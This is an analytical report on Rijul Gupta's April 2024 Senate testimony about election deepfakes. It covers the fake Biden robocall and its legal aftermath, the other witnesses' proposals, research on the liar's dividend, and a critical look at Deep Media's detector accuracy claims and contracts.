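# Rijul Gupta's testimony to the US Senate on election deepfakes, April 2024

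## The hearing, the witnesses and the Biden robocall

On April 16, 2024, Rijul Gupta, founder and chief executive of Deep Media, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about deepfakes and elections. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) and that may mislead or harm people. Deep Media, based in Oakland, California, sells software that detects them. In *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta* (2024), Gupta defined the word similarly and excluded AI-written text, such as ChatGPT's output, because he thought images and sound can manipulate the human brain in ways that text cannot.

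Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, presided over the hearing, "Oversight of AI: Election Deepfakes", as chair of the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was the ranking member, the subcommittee's senior minority senator. The hearing's web page, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists a start time of 2:30 p.m., but the official printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), puts the start at 3:33 p.m. Blumenthal apologized and explained that the full Senate had been in the chamber to hear articles of impeachment from the House. He then swore in the four witnesses, so Gupta gave his spoken testimony under oath.

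One of the two kinds of tool that came up repeatedly was the detector, a program that estimates whether AI made or altered a piece of media. Brian Bothwell of the Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, explained in a GAO podcast that developers train detectors on real and fake media to look for anomalies such as unnatural colors or mouth movements that don't match the sound. The result is usually a probability, so somebody has to decide how high a score justifies taking a video down.

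A watermark is a visible or hidden mark put into media to show where it came from. In *Written Testimony of Zohaib Ahmed, CEO and Founder of Resemble AI* (2024), Ahmed described how his company hides one in speech. Its software puts data into quiet sounds that people don't hear because louder sounds are close to them in pitch and time. Ahmed wrote that a second program can read the data even after someone has compressed the file or changed its speed. A watermark only helps if whoever made the audio used a tool that adds one. Detectors can also check audio that has no watermark, but they can be wrong.

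### The robocall

Blumenthal began by playing a phone call. The printed record contains only a note that the subcommittee showed a video, but Iyer transcribed the words in *Transcript* (2024). A voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told New Hampshire Democrats to skip the state's presidential primary and save their vote for the November election. Voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in November. The calls went out on Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before the primary.

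The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), issued after the hearing, describes how the robocall was made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, which included "malarkey", a favorite word of Biden's. On the Saturday morning Kramer emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician, who used voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs. According to the time stamps, the magician sent back two finished versions about an hour and a quarter later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer then searched campaign finance filings for the phone number of a former state Democratic chair who was running a write-in effort for Biden, and made that number appear on the caller ID. He told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call that seems to come from their own state. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday the calling company had placed 9,581 calls.

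David Scanlan, New Hampshire's Republican secretary of state, told the subcommittee that reporters started phoning him on the Sunday. The former party chair was also getting calls, from acquaintances asking what she meant, and she reported the matter to the attorney general. Scanlan said officials were able to warn voters before the polls opened because many journalists were in the state with little to write about. His written statement, *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* (2024), put the number of voters called at between 5,000 and 25,000, a range that includes the FCC's count. Kramer had asked the calling company for roughly 25,000 calls and later told investigators he had sent 5,000, which may explain the range.

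Scanlan said the robocall did not seem to have had an impact, pointing out that turnout set a record for a Democratic primary with an incumbent president seeking a second term. This is weak evidence, because turnout could have set a record even if a few hundred people had stayed home. The primary was also hard to compare with others, since Biden was not on the ballot and won on write-in votes. Blumenthal made a similar point, and Scanlan agreed that nobody really knows whether the call had an effect.

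Scanlan also called the robocall "kind of primitive" and said a human impressionist could have done the same job, a view somewhat at odds with the rest of the hearing. It bothered him that someone with little technical experience had managed it so easily. The FCC's account mostly supports his view. The borrowed phone number and the calling company's equipment had nothing to do with AI, and the cloned voice replaced a skill that people already had, though it was made in about an hour for $150.

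### What happened to the people behind it

New Hampshire's criminal investigation was still open at the time of the hearing. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all charges, which were 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer did not deny arranging the calls, but testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, that the voter suppression law did not apply because New Hampshire had held its primary in defiance of the Democratic National Committee, which made the vote a meaningless straw poll. The verdict does not show which of these arguments, if either, persuaded the jurors.

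In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which makes it unlawful to transmit false caller ID information with intent to defraud or cause harm. The fine was based more on the false phone number than on the cloned voice. The commission noted that a violation does not depend on what the call says, although voice cloning can help show intent. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had agreed in August to pay $1 million.

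A civil suit did address the message itself. The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer and three companies. Kramer defaulted by never appearing, so the court took the factual allegations as conceded. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge found Kramer liable under the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and two state election laws. The magistrate judge saw no conflict with the acquittal, because the civil claims fell under different statutes and needed a lower standard of proof. The magistrate judge calculated damages of $2,500 per voter and tripled them to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. A district judge entered the judgment in November 2025. According to the League of Women Voters, it also permanently bars Kramer from sending deceptive AI-generated political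 robocalls nationwide.

The League of Women Voters calls this a critical precedent, which seems a bit strong, because nobody defended the case at trial and the magistrate judge assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under that part of the Voting Rights Act. Two of the companies did concede, in a consent judgment that the League announced, that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". Insurance Journal reported in December 2025 that Kramer was refusing to pay either the $22,500 to the voters or the $6 million to the FCC.

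### Gupta and the other witnesses

Blumenthal introduced Gupta as the "visionary founder" of a leading detection company, with a foundation in machine learning from Yale and more than 15 years of writing AI algorithms. He said Gupta had made Deep Media "the gold standard" in fighting deepfake misinformation. Much of this is nearly word for word from Gupta's own statement, so it is probably best read as Deep Media's description of itself, not as the subcommittee's finding. Gupta added that he grew up in a small town in Oklahoma, was building apps and websites at 10 and machine learning applications at 15, and founded Deep Media in 2017 because he "knew deepfakes were coming".

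Ahmed's company, Resemble AI, sells cloned voices as well as tools for catching them. He played four clips of a colleague's voice and invited the room to guess which one was real (it was the second). His proposals were the most elaborate of the day:

- a public database in which every piece of AI-generated election content would be registered, so that voters could look up its origin
- watermarks on all election audio, including campaign messages and candidates' public statements
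- a certification program to set standards for watermarks, with independent security audits
- penalties for malicious use, up to taking away the licenses of broadcasters that knowingly air AI-generated misinformation

The proposal uses watermarks for two purposes. On Resemble's own products, a watermark indicates that a machine made the voice, but on a candidate's genuine speech it would indicate that the recording is authentic. Voters would need to know which kind of watermark a clip had, and how to judge a clip without one, such as a bystander's phone recording of a real speech.

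Ben Colman, chief executive of Reality Defender, had a more basic objection, that bad actors won't use watermarks. He said that at best a wrong mark gives people a false sense of security, and at worst there is nothing to check. He wanted Congress to make platforms responsible for detecting and removing dangerous deepfakes, and to penalize the people who make them and the platforms that fail to stop them. He argued that YouTube already scans uploads for violence, underage imagery and copyrighted songs, and that checking for AI-generated media would add one more step to the same process. In Reality Defender's written statement, he complained that platforms ask users to label their own AI content but do nothing if they don't.

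In his demonstration, Colman played three recordings of Blumenthal claiming to be a diehard fan of the Red Sox, the Royals and the Yankees, then revealed that all three were fake. He expected the next robocalls to be live conversations instead of one recording sent to thousands of people. A fake boss might tell a voter to be at work at six on election morning, or a fake official might tell a poll worker that the precinct had moved.

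Scanlan was the only witness with no product to sell, and he asked for less than the others. He wanted "uniformity and the power of the Federal Government" against deception that spreads nationally, with local cases left to state law enforcement. He also wanted a disclosure on any AI-generated message aimed at voters, and more money and effort for teaching people how elections work and where to find reliable information. He worried that one serious breakdown, or even the appearance of one, could damage confidence and put people off voting, and he thought that trust would be very hard to win back.

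Three of the four witnesses ran companies that sold deepfake detection, and the panel included no independent researcher who studies manipulated media. This doesn't make the three wrong, and they disagreed with each other in useful ways, but their commercial interest was plain. Colman told Hawley, "We need regulations to require the platforms themselves to use us." Ahmed had written that his detector's accuracy was "up to 98%", but he told the hearing that it "has 98 percent accuracy", and nobody on the panel was in a position to ask how it had been tested. Gupta's claims for his own product also went unchallenged. Two advocacy groups, the League of Women Voters and Public Citizen, had written submissions in the record, but neither testified.

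### What the senators wanted to know

Blumenthal repeatedly raised the threat from foreign governments. He said that if a street magician could cause this much trouble, Vladimir Putin or China could cause much more. His main example was a Chinese campaign that used AI-generated images to spread the claim that an American "weather weapon" had caused the wildfires in Hawaii. He also argued that local races may be in more danger than presidential ones, because a fake city council candidate may not get the attention and quick correction that a fake Biden would if the local newspaper has closed.

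Hawley was at least as concerned about sexual images as about elections, and cited a tenth grader in New Jersey whose classmates had used an app to make fake nudes of her. He did not believe platforms would fix this voluntarily, since he said they were already "awash" in real child abuse material. He wanted to let ordinary people sue companies. His office's *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections* described this as a power to sue those who produce or host illegal deepfakes. He told the witnesses that fear of a billion-dollar verdict would get Instagram to adopt new technology.

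Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, thought labels were fine for some uses of AI but would not work for the worst ones, because viewers who believe they are watching the real candidate may never notice the small print underneath. She wanted a law that platforms could cite when they took something down. She gave an example of a photo altered without AI. After two police officers and a paramedic were killed in her state, someone added "Defund the Police" signs to an old rally photo that showed her in the background. X and Meta labeled it as altered, but getting it taken down took about a day.

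Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked who warns voters about deepfakes beforehand. In New Hampshire the warning had come after the calls, and she doubted that states were doing much to prepare people. Scanlan said his state was trying to raise awareness and that he didn't know what more it could do. Colman suggested copying companies that send their own staff fake phishing emails, tell them afterwards that the emails were a test, and repeat the exercise over weeks and months.

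Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island asked where the gaps in the criminal law were, including whether fraud statutes needed changing and whether malicious AI fakery should count toward a racketeering case. None of the witnesses was a criminal lawyer. Scanlan answered that New Hampshire was probably the first state to pursue an election deepfake, and that it would likely take that case to show where the gaps were. He said he would be happy to report back once the case was over, which it was 14 months later, when it ended in an acquittal.

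## What Gupta said deepfakes would do to elections

Gupta described the threat in a written statement and in spoken testimony on the same day. He forecast "major problems" within months only in the written statement, and gave his figures on cost and volume only when he spoke. Deep Media later added a claim about China and Iran in a written answer to Senator Klobuchar. Neither Gupta nor Deep Media gave sources for these claims.

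### Leaving out text

Gupta's written definition covers media that AI has made or altered "in a manner that may harm or mislead the public". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of his spoken testimony, the definition covers such media if it "can be used to harm or mislead", which is much broader because someone could misuse almost any picture. Both versions exclude text. Colman, who spoke just before him, included text in his list of what AI can make to persuade people.

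Text deserves separate treatment because a fake recording looks like evidence that something happened, and a paragraph usually doesn't. Gupta made this point when he wrote that deepfakes "present themselves as reality". But his claim that the brain is "uniquely susceptible" to images and sound goes further.

The stronger claim looks doubtful now, because AI text has turned out to be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, all in typed chats. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. AI moved opinion by about 13 points compared with a non-political chat. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and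 spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to charity. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people moved, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones.

AI's effect on opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test audio or video, so their results don't show whether text is more or less persuasive than either. They do cite other research in which video added only a little to text in political messaging.

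Persuading people to adopt a position is also different from convincing them that a made-up event happened. The earlier studies reviewed in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) are split on whether video is better at the second. One found that video misinformation may be better at changing beliefs, and another questioned whether deepfakes are any more credible than false text. So Gupta may be right that a fake video is better than a fake article at convincing people that something happened, though probably not by as much as "uniquely" suggests. But he had little basis for treating text as the weaker way to influence voters.

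### Cheap, perfect and everywhere

Gupta told the senators that deepfake video cost about ten cents a minute and would soon cost one cent. A 30-second clip already cost only a nickel, so the drop would save almost nothing for someone making a single fake. It would matter to someone making thousands, and Gupta most wanted the senators to understand the scale at which deepfakes could be made.

He also said the quality was "basically perfect now", but other parts of the hearing suggest otherwise. Colman called the Biden robocall "arguably medium-level". Gupta himself showed a clip that he described as the highest-quality deepfake to date, and its makers had used models that were not public, which they would not have needed if ordinary tools were perfect. He may have been thinking of still images. A news extract on DeepMedia's website, from the same month, quotes him saying that AI images had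 been "goofy" a year earlier and were now "perfect". Video clearly had room to improve. In January 2026, a deepfake researcher described a "significant leap" in realism from models that keep people's identities and movements consistent through a clip (University at Buffalo, 2026).

Gupta said that AI's share of the content on online platforms was "approaching as much as 90 percent by 2030". The figure probably comes from *Facing reality?* (2022), a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Harrison, in *Experts*, quotes the report's warning that AI might be generating "as much as 90 percent of online content" by 2026. Gupta's wording is nearly the same, but his date is four years later. Truepic's *Experts Now Suggest 90% of Digital Content Will be Synthetic by 2025* also changes the date, to a year before Europol's.

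Europol credits the estimate to unnamed "experts" and goes on to say that people make most synthetic media for gaming, or to improve services or the quality of life. So the original figure was a guess about all AI-made content, most of it harmless. Gupta cited it while discussing deepfakes, so a listener could easily take it for a forecast about deception.

The year Europol named is almost over. In September UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, put the AI-generated share of information on the internet at around 52 percent, citing the search-optimization company Graphite. An earlier Graphite study, described in the blog post *EU predicts AI supremacy online in 2026* (2025), sampled about 65,000 written articles. Gupta's definition leaves out articles, so a count of them can't show whether his forecast of 90 percent is on track.

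The University at Buffalo article cites an estimate by DeepStrike, a cybersecurity firm, that about 500,000 deepfakes were online in 2023 and about 8 million in 2025. The article puts annual growth at nearly 900 percent, but a sixteenfold rise over two years means the number quadrupled each year, which is growth of 300 percent. Even 8 million deepfakes would be far less than 90 percent of what is online.

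### What happened in 2024

Gupta's written statement included a short-term forecast that is easier to check. He reasoned that advances in AI take 6 to 12 months to reach ordinary users and that investment over the previous six months had been heavy, so "major problems" would follow in the next 3 to 6 months. That window ran from mid-July to mid-October 2024, just before the presidential election. It is narrower than his reasoning supports, because on his figures the effects could have arrived at any time up to April 2025.

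The most detailed check on that year is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Some of these were parodies or chatbot mistakes, but campaign material was the most common kind. For example, one Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

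For the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that getting the same result with actors, impersonators or photo editors would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", misleading media made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. One cheap fake used stage actors to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run, and another slowed down one of her speeches so that she seemed to slur her words.

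Their explanation conflicts directly with Gupta's emphasis on scale. They argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does, because people look for stories that fit what they already believe and find crude fakes good enough. Extra fakes then compete for the attention of the same partisans. If they are right, cutting the price of a minute of video from ten cents to one cent would change very little.

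I would not rely too heavily on the number 78, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have many gaps.

A similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it started in September 2023. Both lists depend on people noticing and reporting fakes, so they would tend to miss fakes in the city council races that worried Blumenthal. Kapoor and Narayanan had already predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, which gave them a stake in the result. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one fake video, but at that price a thousand would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

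Other assessments of the US election mostly agree with theirs. PolitiFact said the Biden robocall stood out "partly because it wasn't repeated". Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told the outlet that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the final weeks, about people eating pets and about hurricane relief. Daniel Schiff, who co-wrote *The Liar's Dividend*, thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and cementing false impressions of candidates. That harm is real, but most readers would take "major problems" to mean something worse.

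*Generative Propaganda* (2025) puts less weight than Kapoor and Narayanan do on cost, quality and distribution in explaining why deceptive deepfakes were not more common. It finds that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it for promotion, because hidden fakes carry legal and reputational risks. This explanation implies that deceptive deepfakes could become more common if people stopped expecting consequences. The 2024 record is also a limited guide to later elections because the tools have improved. The researcher in the University at Buffalo article expected 2026 to bring synthetic performers that react to people in real time, much like the live calls Colman described.

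### The examples he gave

Gupta's written statement sorted election deepfakes by purpose:

- voter intimidation and confusion, with the Biden robocall as the example
- "virtual political assassination", meaning an attack on someone's reputation, such as fake images of Donald Trump's arrest
- redirecting narratives, such as a fabricated Hillary Clinton endorsement of Ron DeSantis
- the illusion of groundswell support, such as manipulated images of Trump with Black supporters, or Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, speaking Spanish

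In his spoken testimony, Gupta added a deepfake of Biden announcing a military draft, dropped Adams, and moved the Clinton endorsement into the category of political assassination, so the categories are evidently loose. He did not tell the subcommittee who had made any of these images and videos, or whether the makers had labeled them. This matters because a picture of Trump's arrest could be a smear or a joke, depending on who posted it and with what caption.

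Adams speaking Spanish is the oddest entry. A politician might well order such a recording himself to reach more residents, and Kapoor and Narayanan class a candidate's open use of AI translation as non-deceptive. Deep Media was in this business too, and in a 2023 presentation it listed "life-like synthetic audio and video content for cross-language translation" first among the things it did. Gupta could reply that listeners may still believe the mayor speaks their language. That would be misleading, but much less so than inventing a crowd of supporters.

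Events in 2024 supported his broader point that people would use deepfakes to make politicians "seem more relatable" as well as to attack them. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won the presidency that year after a campaign that used AI-generated cartoon avatars to soften his image. Trump shared images of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, which fits the groundswell category. Some of the images were AI-generated, and two were real photographs of a supporter. One post carried a satire label. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a campaign could have got similar pictures by handing out T-shirts at a rally.

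### China, Iran and the 2020 election

At the hearing, Gupta said that Deep Media was monitoring Chinese and other foreign deepfake campaigns, but he declined to give specifics for national security reasons. Deep Media's later *Questions for the Record* (2024), however, refers to "recent discoveries confirming China and Iran's Deepfake influence targeting the US 2020 election".

The answer does not identify the discoveries, who made them, or what the deepfakes showed. It also leaves open whether any voter saw them, since a government can target an election with material it prepares but never releases. "Influence" implies more than preparation. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the widespread fears about deepfakes before the 2020 election were not borne out. This doesn't rule out a foreign attempt, but Deep Media's sentence is not good evidence that deepfakes influenced anyone in 2020.

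### Dismissing real recordings as fake

Gupta thought the greatest danger was what fakes do to genuine material. In writing he called plausible deniability the "most alarming aspect" of deepfakes, and aloud he said the result was more likely to resemble *1984* than *The Terminator*. Researchers call the benefit to the person who lies the "liar's dividend", a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. The argument goes roughly like this:

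1. People know that AI can produce a convincing recording of anyone.
2. A politician caught out by a genuine recording can therefore call it a deepfake.
3. Enough voters believe this, or become unsure, for the politician to keep their support.
4. Genuine recordings then lose their power to hold politicians to account, and public trust declines more generally.

The second step is plainly true, and it doesn't require modern AI. In 2017 an American mayor, Jim Fouts, dismissed tapes of his derogatory remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed the tapes were authentic. The third step is doubtful. Schiff and colleagues had published a test of it two months before the hearing.

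The researchers ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read about it, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. Everyone except a control group then saw a response the researchers had written for the politician. In one version the politician said that it is hard to know what is true these days, and in another he or she blamed opponents. The table gives the change in support for the politician, in standard deviations, for the two experiments that used both text and video.

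| Politician's claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Opponents are behind this | +0.15 | +0.21 | no significant change | +0.14 |

The effects for text reports are fairly large for a single short statement. In the 2021 experiment, 44 percent of those who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a false claim that the story was misinformation. That claim also worked better than apologizing, and at least as well as a plain denial. But if a plain denial works nearly as well, little of the benefit may come from the existence of deepfakes.

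The dividend was mostly absent for video. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the politician called the video a deepfake but only called the written story false, and voters may find it harder to believe that someone went to the trouble of faking a video. The experiments also found no effect on trust in the media, which counts against the last step of the argument. But trust was already low, at 23 to 33 percent in the control groups, and a survey can't detect damage that builds over years.

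These results fit Gupta's argument poorly, because he was worried about people dismissing images, audio and video, and the clearest evidence of a dividend was for text, which he had left out of his definition. A possible reason is in his statement, where he wrote that the human brain is "wired to believe what it sees and hears". People who are inclined to believe a fake video should also be inclined to believe a real one, even when the politician in it calls it fake. His two fears could both come true only if viewers trusted video at first and lost that trust as they saw more fakes.

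Slight evidence suggests this may be happening. Falsely calling a real video a deepfake worked in only one case, in the later experiment, when just 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in 2021. But that experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited people through a different survey company, so the researchers could not tell which difference mattered. Both experiments predate the recent improvement in AI video, and neither tested audio alone, which is what Fouts was trying to explain away.

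## What Gupta said detectors could do, and the evidence for it

If politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as fake, a reliable detector would help both by exposing fakes and by helping to show that real recordings are genuine. In his written statement, Gupta was fairly modest about how close the technology was, writing that detection platforms "show great promise" even against the best deepfakes. In his spoken testimony he went further, saying that Deep Media was "setting the gold standard", and he ended his opening statement with a demonstration.

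### The demonstration

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Gupta began with slides on the spread of deepfakes and their harm to society, then showed examples of real and fake content. He told the senators that a detector must catch fakes without flagging real content as fake. Gupta said Deep Media's rates of false positives (real media flagged as fake) and false negatives (fake media passed as real) were "very, very low", but he didn't give the rates, describe the test behind them or cite an outside evaluation.

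He then showed "how an AI sees audio", a yellow and blue graph that was evidently a spectrogram, which plots the frequencies in a sound over time and uses color to show their strength. The detector had correctly judged the recording to be real. Gupta also played a political deepfake and a genuine video in which the software tracked key points on a person's face. He ended with the clip he called the "highest quality deepfake made to date", and said "we picked it up".

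Deep Media's *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection* (2023), a set of slides from five months before the hearing, gives the steps in more detail:

1. The software splits a video into frames and extracts the sound.
2. It finds the faces and voices.
3. Some detectors check the faces for unnatural movements and inconsistencies, while others check the voices for odd patterns in pitch and speech sounds.
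4. The software combines the detectors' results, taking account of how confident each one is, and reports a verdict.

Gupta told the senators the detector's results for three of the clips, and all three were correct. This is weak evidence because Deep Media chose the clips, and a detector that was right only 80 percent of the time would get all three right about half the time.

### Training detectors on the company's own fakes

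Gupta said Deep Media was "both the cat and the mouse". It builds its own generators, keeps them private, and trains its detectors on the fakes they produce. Fox Business' *Pentagon turns to AI to help detect deepfakes* quotes the company as saying that "the better our detectors get, the better our generators get as well". This method lets Deep Media make as many fakes as it wants and know for certain that each one is fake. If its generators are more advanced than public ones, its detectors may also be able to detect kinds of fakes that nobody has posted yet.

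Tech Brew's *Meet the company working with the Air Force to detect deepfakes* (2022) reported that Deep Media made money both by creating deepfakes and by detecting them. Its dubbing tool, DubSync, could make someone appear to speak any of ten languages. Gupta told the senators that the company didn't give out its generative technology. That could still be true if customers received only the finished videos.

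A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and other generators may leave different traces. A specialist told the Columbia Journalism Review that detectors "become out of date if they haven't seen new data types". So Deep Media could keep improving at catching the fakes it makes itself without getting much better at catching those made by others.

The 2023 slides suggest that this is a serious concern for voices. One slide breaks down about 593,000 fake voice samples by the software that made them. Deep Media's generator made 500,000 of them, or 84 percent, using only 25 speakers. Another 20,000 came from ElevenLabs, whose software produced the Biden robocall. Samples labeled "Wild Generation", which presumably means fakes collected online, made up about 4 percent. Deep Media may have given the smaller groups extra weight in training, but a detector could do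 well on this mix mainly by learning what Deep Media's fakes sound like.

The last clip in the demonstration is Gupta's best evidence against this concern, since he said its makers had used their own unreleased models, but it is only one clip.

### The accuracy figures

Ahmed's 98 percent was the only accuracy figure any of the three vendors gave aloud. His written statement makes clear that the figure covers only audio, but he did not say what he had tested the detector on. Resemble AI had, however, put a free version online that outsiders could try.

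Colman didn't give an accuracy figure. He said Reality Defender assumes it will never know for certain whether a clip is real, so it reports a probability, such as 95 or 62 percent, which a platform can treat as one signal among many. Accuracy is how often a detector is right across a whole test, while a probability score applies to a single clip. A score of 95 percent is reliable only if about 95 of every 100 clips with that score turn out to be fake, which also needs testing. Gupta later told Blumenthal that Deep Media supplies probability scores too, so the two products may be more alike than the presentations suggested.

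Deep Media has published or repeated several figures outside the hearing:

- The November 2023 slides give 98 percent for voices, 98 percent for faces and 85 percent for text.
- In May 2024 the figure was 99 percent for images, audio and video, according to Best of AI's *Fooled by AI?* (2024), a summary of a Washington Post investigation.
- In October 2024 Gupta wrote that the company regularly achieved "more than 95%" on images, audio and video, in an article quoted by Edwards (2024).

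Tech Brew's *How this deepfake detection startup is working with the Pentagon* (2023) reported that Deep Media released its public platform in August 2023. The slides came out three months later, and their overall figures for voices and faces were just short of 99 percent. But the best single voice detector and the best single face detector each scored 99 percent, which may be the source of the later claim.

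The overall figures for voices and text match the simple average of three detectors' figures, so they don't show any gain from combining detectors, although Deep Media presents the combination as a strength of its system. The overall figure for faces is higher than the average of the three but lower than the best detector's figure.

The slides also show that Deep Media tested its face detectors on four research datasets, three of which (CelebDF, DeeperForensics and DFDC) are on its list of training data. The company may have kept some videos back for testing, which is standard practice. Even so, the test videos would come from the same generators and similar filming conditions as the training videos, so they would be easier to detect than new fakes from elsewhere. Deep Media also argues in the slides that its own dataset is of much higher quality than DFDC. If so, a good score on DFDC doesn't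 show much about how well the detectors work on high-quality fakes.

According to the slides, his detectors need more work on very low-resolution video. Gupta thought this was one of the areas where viewers were easiest to fool, and he had warned in his written statement that simple fakes are "highly effective" on low-resolution phone screens and in places with poor internet connections.

### What 99 percent accuracy means on a platform

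Even if the highest figure is correct, a detector's usefulness depends on the base rate, the share of checked media that is fake. Suppose a platform checks a million clips, of which 1 percent are fake, and its detector correctly classifies 99 percent of both the fake and the real clips. The detector catches 9,900 of the 10,000 fakes, but it also wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 real clips, so half of its flags are wrong. The table includes the same calculation for 95 percent, the lower bound in Gupta's October 2024 claim.

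| Detector accuracy | Share of clips that are fake | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 98% |

A platform can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before it flags anything, but it will then miss more fakes. Flags are much more likely to be right when a journalist or an intelligence analyst checks only suspicious clips. If half of those clips are fake, 99 percent of the flags from the 99 percent detector will be right. Gupta's detectors could therefore be useful to the reporters he said he had helped but still be a poor basis for automatic removal.

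Some genuine files are also likely to trigger more false alarms than others. Oren Etzioni of TrueMedia, which makes a detection tool, told Marketplace that noise or slight editing in a genuine file can set off an alert. In an election, a detector might wrongly flag a bystander's noisy phone recording of something a candidate really said, which would give the candidate a technical-looking reason to deny it.

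Even a correct flag doesn't show that a clip is misleading, because detectors also flag openly labeled translations and parodies made with AI. If AI came to make up 90 percent of online content, as Gupta forecast, nearly all flags would be correct but almost useless for finding deception.

### The Washington Post investigation

Gupta testified that Deep Media had helped journalists, including Geoff Fowler of the Washington Post, detect deepfakes. Less than a month later, the Post published an investigation of companies that sell deepfake detection. It reported that Deep Media's only machine learning engineer had finished an undergraduate degree in astrophysics two years earlier. Based on LinkedIn profiles, the company appeared to employ no PhDs, AI specialists or forensic scientists.

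LinkedIn profiles can be incomplete, and Gupta had worked in machine learning himself. But the company's own slides also suggest a small technical team. They name Ryan Ofman, the head of science communication, as the leader of its detection work, and list his experience as three years of building algorithms as a student at Yale. Built In's *Deep Media*, a company profile, lists 50 employees but doesn't specify how many work on detection.

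Wael Abd-Almageed, a Clemson University professor who specializes in deepfakes, made the more important criticism that saying "trust me" doesn't work in science. A small team of recent graduates can build a good detector, and an outside test would show whether this team had.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Post that he had spoken to four developers that month who claimed almost perfect detection. He said startups can inflate their scores because they often train a model on a particular set of deepfakes and then test it on the same kind. The overlap between Deep Media's training and test datasets fits this description fairly well. Farid has his own detection company, Get Real Labs, so he is not a neutral critic. The company combines machine learning with reverse image searches and checks on shadows, geometry and compression, and he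 conceded that the science was not yet good enough to give clients one final answer.

Gupta's best argument against relying on experts was scale. He told Blumenthal that platforms would need 10 or 20 times as many people as the trust and safety teams they had fired, and that "AI must be fought with AI". Farid seems to agree in part. In an article by Kupferschmidt (2026), he acknowledges that the amount of AI-generated misinformation is overwhelming, but still recommends combining human expertise with forensic techniques. The base-rate problem adds to the difficulty, because a detector that checks everything can give human reviewers more false alarms than fakes.

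### Contracts and clients

The Post counted five military contracts since late 2022. Best of AI puts their total value at nearly $2 million, while another summary of the Post article puts it at over $2 million. Both summaries describe the largest known award, $1.25 million to build a custom detector that would help the Air Force counter Russian and Chinese information warfare. AIwire (2023) published Deep Media's announcement of that program in May 2023. ExecutiveGov also reported that the company had partnered with the Air Force Research Laboratory on deepfake detection.

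The slides also list a "$25M CRADA" with the same laboratory. A CRADA is a cooperative research and development agreement, in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment or data. US law doesn't allow the laboratory to pay the partner under such an agreement, so the $25 million was not a contract payment and doesn't belong in the total. It may be the estimated value of the shared resources. The $1.25 million award shows that the Air Force thought the research was worth funding, but it doesn't establish that the detectors were accurate.

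Gupta told the subcommittee that Deep Media was also part of SemaFor, a program on manipulated media run by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. Seven months earlier, Ofman had emailed a university team in SemaFor to propose a joint application for $75,000 in research funding (*STTR Partnership*, 2023). Ofman wrote that Deep Media had been "keeping an eye on your work", which sounds as if the company was not yet in the program, though it could have joined before the hearing.

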